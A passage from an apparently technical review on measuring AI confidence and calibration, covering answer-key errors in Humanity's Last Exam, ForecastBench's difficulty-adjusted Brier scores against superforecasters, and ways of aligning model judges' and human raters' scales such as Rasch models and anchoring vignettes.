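A second model with the same skill but unrelated mistakes would still be right on 90% of the remaining questions it answered with 90% confidence and 30% of those it answered with 30% confidence, so its calibration error would still be 0. Real models share many mistakes, so the screen also raises the calibration error of models that were not used in it, but probably by less.

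The early results fit this account but do not prove it. On the text-only questions, the four screening models with published scores averaged 4.8% accuracy and an error of 85.5 points. The other four averaged 7.9% and 81 points. But some models in the second group were newer, and Grok 2, which was not used for screening, had the highest error, at 89 points. The screening models scored above zero because their answers vary from run to run.

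These errors are therefore a poor guide to how overconfident the models were on ordinary questions. A calibrated model that stated 80% confidence on every submission would have a calibration error of 80 points on the ones it got wrong. Phan and colleagues read the high errors as a sign of hallucination, meaning confident false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have an error of 100 points without ever hallucinating.

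*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses a different mix of questions, and whether models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the category. Models were severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions. On questions classed as unknowable, the best-calibrated models were slightly underconfident because they stated 25%, the lowest value available, even when they were right far more often.

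### Corrections to the answer key

Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to select questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 10% of submissions have a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the questions with correct keys. Of every 100 submissions, the screen keeps 18 correctly keyed questions and all 10 wrongly keyed ones, so the share with a wrong key rises from 10% to 36%. Human review should remove many of these, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After an audit and corrections, they estimated that experts disagreed with the published answer on 15.4% of the public questions.

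Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. They then tested eight models before and after the corrections, using the exam's official formula for calibration error. The table gives results for seven of these models on the text-only questions.

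| Model | Accuracy, original | Error, original | Accuracy, corrected | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 38.8% | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 48.2% | 49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 56 | 36.4% | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 66 | 38.2% | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 73 | 29.0% | 63 |

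Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points for all seven models. Their average confidence over the full set hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from answers that the original key had marked wrong. Calibration error fell much more on the questions with a corrected problem or answer, from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 and from 70 to 28 for DeepSeek.

The order of the models was fairly stable. No pair swapped places, although Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 tied at 56 on the original questions and were 3 points apart on the corrected ones. The corrected key is also open to dispute. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. They used language models to flag suspect questions and suggest repairs, so the key may match models' answers too often, although human experts made the final decisions.

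These results show that two evaluators could report calibration errors 10 points apart for the same model, using the same formula, if one used the original questions and the other the corrected ones. Different question sets could create the same gap between two models from different tables. That gap is too small to explain the 31 points between the second- and third-placed models on the autumn 2026 leaderboard, and both of those figures come from one evaluator.

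A much smaller change to the question set can reverse a small gap between models. In the original results, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89 and Grok 2 had 87. When Phan and colleagues left out the questions with images, about 14% of the exam, GPT-4o had 88 and Grok 2 had 89.

### Brier scores on different forecasts

In forecasting, most predictions are graded by what actually happens, but agents often answer different questions at different times. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that a forecaster's average Brier score therefore depends partly on which events it forecast. For example, someone who predicts only whether the sun will rise will have a nearly perfect score.

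The Brier score of a forecaster who knows nothing also varies with how they guess and how many options the question has. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives 0.333 for a forecaster who picks random numbers between 0 and 1. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives 0.25 for one who always says 0.5, and *ConfidenceBench* gives 0.1875 for one who guesses among four options and states 25%. A score of 0.18 is therefore much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, but barely better than guessing on a question with four options.

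Published comparisons can also mix medians and means. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that experts did far better than OpenAI's o3, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352. But 0.0225 is the experts' median, the score a forecast of 85% gets when the event happens. Their mean was much higher, at 0.1573, because a few bad misses raise a mean much more than a median. If o3's score is a mean, as reported Brier scores usually are, o3 had a better mean score than the experts.

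### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket and generates others from databases such as Yahoo! Finance.

On a shared set of questions, *ForecastBench* (2024) reports average Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on that set. The superforecasters answered only once, in mid-2024, while new models keep answering new questions. To compare the new models with the superforecasters, ForecastBench has to estimate how hard each question was.

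*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the adjustment. It starts with the ordinary Brier score for question $i$, subtracts an estimate $\gamma_i$ of that question's difficulty, and adds back the average difficulty $\bar\gamma$:

$$\text{ABS}_i = \text{BS}_i - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma.$$

For database questions, the difficulty estimate comes from all the agents' scores. The statistical model treats each score as the sum of an agent effect, a question effect and noise. In a hypothetical example with three agents and two equally large rounds of questions, superforecasters answer only round 1, a new model answers only round 2, and an old model answers both.

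| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | | 0.15 |
| Old model | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| New model | | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The old model scored 0.10 worse in round 2, so the method treats round 2 as 0.10 harder. If round 1 has a difficulty of 0 and round 2 has 0.10, the average is 0.05. The superforecasters' adjusted score is $0.10 - 0 + 0.05 = 0.15$, and the new model's is $0.18 - 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.13$, so the new model now ranks first despite its worse raw score.

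The comparison depends on the old model, the only agent that answered both rounds. Without it, we couldn't tell whether the new model's 0.18 came from harder questions or a worse model. A chain of models can also link the rounds if each model answers some of the same questions as the next, but errors can build up along the chain.

Besides overlap, the method requires that a harder round be harder by the same amount for everyone. The old model's training data may have been out of date by round 2, which would have hurt its score but not the new model's. If round 2 was only 0.05 harder, the new model would have scored 0.13 on round 1, behind the superforecasters' 0.10. *An IRT forecasting model* proposes a more flexible method from educational testing, which also estimates how sharply each question separates good forecasters from bad ones, but it still needs overlapping answers or some other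 link.

Market questions are linked differently, through the market price. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code from August 2026, explains that on the tournament leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. An agent that copies the price therefore scores exactly zero before ForecastBench adds back the average. The superforecasters scored −0.0173, slightly better than the market. No agent needs to have answered both sets of questions, but the comparison assumes that market prices reflected equally good information in both periods. If prices have improved since 2024, a forecaster whose skill stayed the same would now look worse.

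ForecastBench averages the database and market scores separately and gives the two averages equal weight. The superforecasters had 521 resolved database questions and 57 resolved market questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each database question.

Since March 2026, ForecastBench has converted the result to a Brier Index:

$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\overline{\text{ABS}}}\right),$$

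where $\overline{\text{ABS}}$ is the average adjusted score, with any negative average counted as 0. Perfect forecasts get 100, and always saying 0.5 gets 50 if no adjustment is needed. The conversion keeps the ranking but not the incentive to be honest. For a single question, the index falls in proportion to the forecast's distance from the outcome, so an agent that believes an event is 70% likely would do best to say 100%. After a reader raised this, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the problem and explained that the ranking on ForecastBench is unaffected.

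### Models against superforecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model, 0.101. By the time the institute published *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the superforecasters had 0.086 and the two best AI entries, from Cassi AI and xAI, had 0.103. The superforecasters' published score had gone from 0.096 to 0.081 to 0.086 although they made no new forecasts, so comparing a model's score from one update with the human score from another can mislead.

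In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems on its leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first that month, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, so the claim is that the remaining gap could be due to chance. The leaderboard also allows tools, extra information and combinations of models, so it compares whole systems with people. In the 2024 results that *Foresight Arena* lists, seeing the crowd's forecast improved the best model's score from 0.136 to 0.122.

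Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputes the claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single panel in 2024, and that the statistical link to today's models gets weaker every month. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term ones drawn from databases. The first objection is hard to dismiss, since the adjustment can't show whether the link between the two periods still holds. But an error in the link could favour either side, so the objection doesn't show that superforecasters are ahead.

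Giving new models the old questions would avoid the adjustment. *AIA Forecaster* did this with an earlier set of 498 ForecastBench questions and claimed parity with superforecasters. However, the outcomes of old questions may already be known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against trusting parity claims based on resolved questions because information about the outcome can leak into a model's training data or search results. It also reports a test on 177 resolved questions in which a model scored 0.0999 and the human crowd scored 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the model's score to 0.0934, so the ranking depended on whether the researchers recalibrated its forecasts.

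If a new panel of superforecasters answered the same unresolved questions as current models on the same days, testers would avoid both the leaks and the adjustment. They could also compare calibration itself, which an adjusted Brier score doesn't isolate.

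## Probabilities given by model judges and human raters

On ForecastBench, later events show which forecasts were good. Many answers can't be checked this way, so developers ask a model judge or a person how likely each answer is to be correct. Suppose judge A rates one answer 0.6 and judge B rates a different answer 0.7. If developers use a program that accepts every answer rated above 0.65, they are assuming that the two judges would have given about the same rating to the same answer.

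### Severity, range and the question

Judges differ in severity when one gives lower scores than another to the same answers. They differ in range when one spreads its scores from 0.1 to 0.9 and another keeps them between 0.8 and 0.9. They may also be answering different questions. If a long solution has one faulty step but reaches the right result, a judge might give the probability that every step is right (near 0), the probability that the result is right (near 1), or the share of the solution that is right (perhaps 0.8).

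Most evidence on these differences comes from marks and ratings, not probabilities. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model marked 30 points above the human marks and the most severe marked 189 points below them. Yet every model's marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, so a developer who looked only at correlations would have missed the 219-point gap between those two models. On four sets of English essays, the average marks of two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

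The models also seemed to use a narrower range of marks than people. They gave the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points more than the human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Part of this difference arises because the essays with the highest human marks include some that the human marker overrated. To correct for this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's marks and compared the models' marks with the other person's. The models still used a narrower range on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and they used a wider range on the fourth.

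Judges' scores cluster at different points on the scale depending on the task. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that good responses nearly always got high ratings, often above 8 out of 10, and that worse responses got only slightly lower ones. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), on clinical scoring, cites several studies in which model judges avoided both ends of the scale. The response scale also affects scores, as it did for Dai and Wang. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), narrow or shifted ranges produced lower scores even after conversion to a common 0 to 100 scale.

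### Averaging raw scores

When judges use different score ranges, the one with the widest range can decide the ranking. In this example, three judges score answers X, Y and Z.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

B and C both rank Y first and X last. But the mean gives A's ranking, with X first and Z last, because A's scores differ by up to 0.8 while B's and C's differ by only 0.08. A shared threshold has a similar problem, since at 0.7 A accepts only X, while B and C accept everything.

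Researchers still average raw scores. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) takes a weighted average of the raw scores from the judges it predicts will be most reliable for each case. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal advice, uses the median of three judges' scores so that one strict or lenient judge can't determine the result. In the table, the median gives the same ranking as B and C.

Another remedy is to standardise each judge's scores by subtracting the judge's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) tried on a panel of 12 models. In the table, this also puts Y first, with X and Z tied. But standardising is a mistake if A's scores range widely because A can tell true claims from false ones, like forecaster G, while B and C give nearly the same number to everything, like F. A's ranking should then count for more. Correctness labels are needed to check whether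 this is the case.

Standardising also assumes that all the judges saw equally good answers. If B received a better batch, subtracting B's mean would remove a real difference in quality.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which exam boards use for human markers, estimates severity and quality together. In its simplest form, a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer meets a criterion, and

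$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_i.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a favourable verdict, $\theta_n$ is the quality of answer $n$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of judge $j$ and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of criterion $i$. For an answer of quality 2 and a criterion of difficulty 0, a judge of severity 0 will give a favourable verdict 88% of the time, and a judge of severity 1 will do so 73% of the time.

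Under this model, the comparison of two answers doesn't depend on who judged them. Suppose one judge assesses X and Y on the same criterion and accepts exactly one of them. The odds that it accepted X are

$$\frac{P(\text{X accepted, Y rejected})}{P(\text{X rejected, Y accepted})} = \frac{e^{\theta_X-\alpha_j-\delta_i}}{e^{\theta_Y-\alpha_j-\delta_i}} = e^{\theta_X-\theta_Y}.$$

The judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty cancel out, so if X is better by 1 unit, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in X's favor whether the judge is strict or lenient.

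This holds only if each judge is equally severe on every answer and criterion, all judges respond to the same quality, and no verdict influences another. If different judges assessed X and Y, they must also have assessed some of the same answers, which link the judges as shared models link the rounds of ForecastBench.

The model corrects for differences in severity between raters but not for differences in range. Suppose rater A's log-odds of accepting an answer equal the answer's quality, while rater B's equal half its quality. When quality is 2, A accepts 88% of answers and B accepts 73%. When quality is −2, A accepts 12% and B accepts 27%. B is stricter than A on good answers and more lenient on poor ones, so a single severity value can't describe how B differs from A.

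Such a judge's verdicts misfit the model, which the tester can detect from the residuals. Each residual is the verdict, coded 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability, divided by the standard deviation that the model predicts. If a judge fits the model, the squared residuals should average about 1. When the judge rejects an answer that the model gave an 88% chance of acceptance, the squared residual is 7.4. One such rejection is unremarkable, but repeated ones are suspicious. The pattern of the residuals matters as well as their size, because B's verdicts would be less favourable than predicted on good answers and more favourable on poor ones.

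Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat misfit as information about the judges or the criteria and don't adjust the model to remove it. *Who can we trust?* (2026) does adjust the model, giving each judge who compares pairs of answers a separate discrimination parameter. This can describe differences in range, but the odds above become $e^{a_j(\theta_X-\theta_Y)}$, where $a_j$ is the judge's discrimination, so the judge no longer cancels out. Judges then agree on which answer is better but not on how much better it is.

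A tester could apply the same idea to stated probabilities by modelling their log-odds. Correcting for severity then means multiplying a judge's odds by a constant. If judge B is 1 log-odds unit more severe than judge A, B's probability of 0.7 (odds of 2.33) becomes 0.86 on A's scale (odds of 6.34). This correction is a Platt map with the exponent fixed at 1, and letting the exponent vary would also correct for range.

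The tester can fit this map without any correctness labels, so the map aligns the judges only with each other. If the whole panel is overconfident, its aligned scores will be overconfident too. Adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves all the predictions unchanged, so something outside the model has to fix the zero point, and Sunkavalli used the human marks for this.

### Rasch models fitted to model judges

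Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models rate social media comments on ten items, from disrespect to calls for genocide. They then placed the models on a scale already set from human ratings. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person.

A single severity figure did not describe the models well, because 30 of the 90 combinations of model and item departed significantly from the model's overall severity. All nine models were readier than expected to call a comment hate speech, but generally less ready to agree that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol's reading of the largest disagreements suggests that the models interpreted the severe items more literally than people did and the general label more broadly. Subtracting a constant can't correct this difference in how the judges interpret the question.

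For ratings with several levels, the Rasch model adds a threshold for each step up the scale, and higher steps should have higher thresholds. On the items about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' thresholds were out of order, although the models agreed well with each other about violence. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that if one judge uses all five levels and another only three, the second judge's ratings provide no data for the missing thresholds, so a tester can't compare the two judges' parameters directly.

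Two panels of raters may be measuring different things even when the Rasch model fits both. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted it separately to eight people's and 17 small models' ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries. The residuals looked satisfactory in both panels, but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. With the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69.

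The human and model panels also had trouble with different cases. Cong and colleagues averaged the size of the residuals for each summary and criterion, and the averages for people and models correlated at 0.15. The models' ratings were especially erratic for consistency with the source article, and the people's for coherence. A model could therefore match the experts' ranking fairly well and still be a poor substitute for a person on a particular summary.

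### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have another way to align people's scales. Each respondent rates their own situation and those of a few imaginary people, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes that are the same for everyone. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2004, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than the Mexican respondents did, but they also rated the imaginary people higher. After the researchers corrected for this difference, Mexico ranked above China.

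For judges, the vignettes would be fixed answers that everyone scores.

| | Weak fixed answer | Middling fixed answer | Strong fixed answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Judge B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A's new answer ranks higher than B's, even though B's has the higher raw score, because A placed its new answer above the middling one and B placed its own below it. This ranking uses only the order of each judge's scores. B's 0.70 is two-thirds of the way from its score for the weak answer to its score for the middling one. If equal steps on each judge's scale also represent equal differences in quality, that corresponds to 0.40 on A's scale.

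The method assumes response consistency, meaning that a judge uses the scale the same way for the fixed cases as for the new ones. A model might break this assumption by assigning higher probabilities to answers it wrote itself, or by recognising the fixed answers from a public benchmark.

The method also assumes vignette equivalence: every judge sees a fixed case as being at the same level, apart from random error. This assumption is a serious obstacle to comparing confidence. If judge A gives a fixed answer a probability of 0.5 and judge B gives it 0.75, B may use higher numbers for the same level of confidence, or B may know something that makes the answer more likely. The method attributes the whole difference to how the judges use the scale, so it removes the difference in belief that the tester wanted to measure.

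Fixed cases with known probabilities would help, such as the claim that a ball drawn from a bag of 70 red and 30 white balls will be red. All judges have the same information about the bag. But response consistency is doubtful in such cases, because a model can calculate 0.7 for the bag and still write 0.95 for nearly every answer about history.

There seem to be no published tests of anchoring vignettes on models' stated probabilities. The closest work is Sunkavalli's use of anchor essays, which, unlike vignettes, people had already marked. With 100 anchor essays per model, subtracting each model's average error reduced its typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. With ten anchor essays, the typical error was 167. Correcting for range as well reduced it to 154, which was not clearly better.

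These corrections greatly affect which essays pass. With a pass mark of 600 points, one severe model wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against the human marks. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. A correction can also become outdated when the model changes. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points on the same essays.

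### How well calibrated model judges are

Correctness labels can test a judge's probabilities directly. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) asked 13 models to rate the correctness of answers with a single number from 0 to 1. The answers came from eight tasks, including mathematics, programming and summarising, with 40 answers per task. The eight main judges were small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Their Brier scores averaged 0.414, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always giving 0.5. Four somewhat stronger models averaged 0.299, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232.

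Recalibration helped most when it used answers from the task it was applied to. A Platt map fitted on one task worsened the main judges' Brier score on another in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling with 16 graded answers from the new task worsened it in 9% of cases and improved the average by 0.171. The resulting average of about 0.243 is still barely better than the 0.25 from always giving a probability of 0.5, and temperature scaling can't improve the judges' weak AUROC of 0.61. Much of the gain probably came from pulling extreme scores towards the middle.

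A tester can't tell from accuracy alone whether a calibration map fitted on one task will work on another. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.25 to half the answers and 0.75 to the rest. On one task, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are correct. On another, 75% of the first group and 25% of the second are correct. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

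Judges that choose between two answers can also be badly overconfident. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. The ECE of the judges' stated confidence ranged from 11.8 points for a large Qwen3 model, which was right on 77% of the pairs, to 74.2 points for Mistral-Nemo, which was right on 20%.

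Six of the 14 models were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The scoring rule may be one reason. If a judge had to pick the correct answer in both orders of presentation, guessing would succeed only a quarter of the time. Some of the measured overconfidence would then come from comparing a judge's confidence in one choice with its accuracy on both, which is harder to achieve.

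In automated grading, models' confidence clusters near the top of the scale. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide whether students' science answers met the marking criteria. With stated confidence and token probability combined, 86% of the confidence scores were above 0.8 and only 0.62% were below 0.2. The models' verdicts were right about 70% to 78% of the time, on average.

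Part of this clustering comes from what the models were asked. They gave their confidence in their own yes-or-no verdict, and a confidence below 0.5 would mean that the opposite verdict was more likely, so the lower half of the scale has little use. Afrin and Shihab's judges scored the answer itself, so a bad answer should get a score near 0. To compare the two kinds of judge, a tester has to convert each verdict into a probability that the answer is correct, so a "no" with 0.9 confidence becomes 0.1.

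The clustering makes a shared threshold nearly useless, since a cut-off of 0.5 would let almost every verdict through. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise setting thresholds separately for each model and each method of measuring confidence. Even with a good threshold, graders that had to keep errors to 5% could handle only about 11% to 20% of the verdicts without human review in the best runs. Calibration also varied between models. On the chemistry answers, the four larger models had ECEs from 0.093 to 0.197 for stated confidence.

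### People and models on the same items

Most direct comparisons between people and models measure their confidence in their own answers. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), online participants each answered 10 questions from a set of 2,000 that the researchers had also given to models. The participants were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time. Every model was more confident than the participants, and models about as accurate as the participants were far more overconfident.

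The average gap is small, but some of the errors behind it are larger. When people were 100% sure, they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 at that confidence level. People's overconfidence shrank as they became less certain, while the models showed a sharply different pattern. A score of 100% might therefore deserve similar trust whether it comes from a person or a model, but the same would not be true of lower scores.

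*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and models were both overconfident on the same tasks, but their confidence was similarly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. According to *Metacognition in LLMs*, the same group found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done. A correction to a person's confidence ratings could therefore become outdated during a session as the person learns from the results.

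Whether a severity correction would work for confidence depends on how agents differ. The 20 models in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* largely agreed on which factual questions were hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't solve it. This is close to a difference in severity, so a Rasch-type correction might suit it, although the corrected scores would still help little in choosing between two models. On mathematics and scientific programming, no single ranking described the models.
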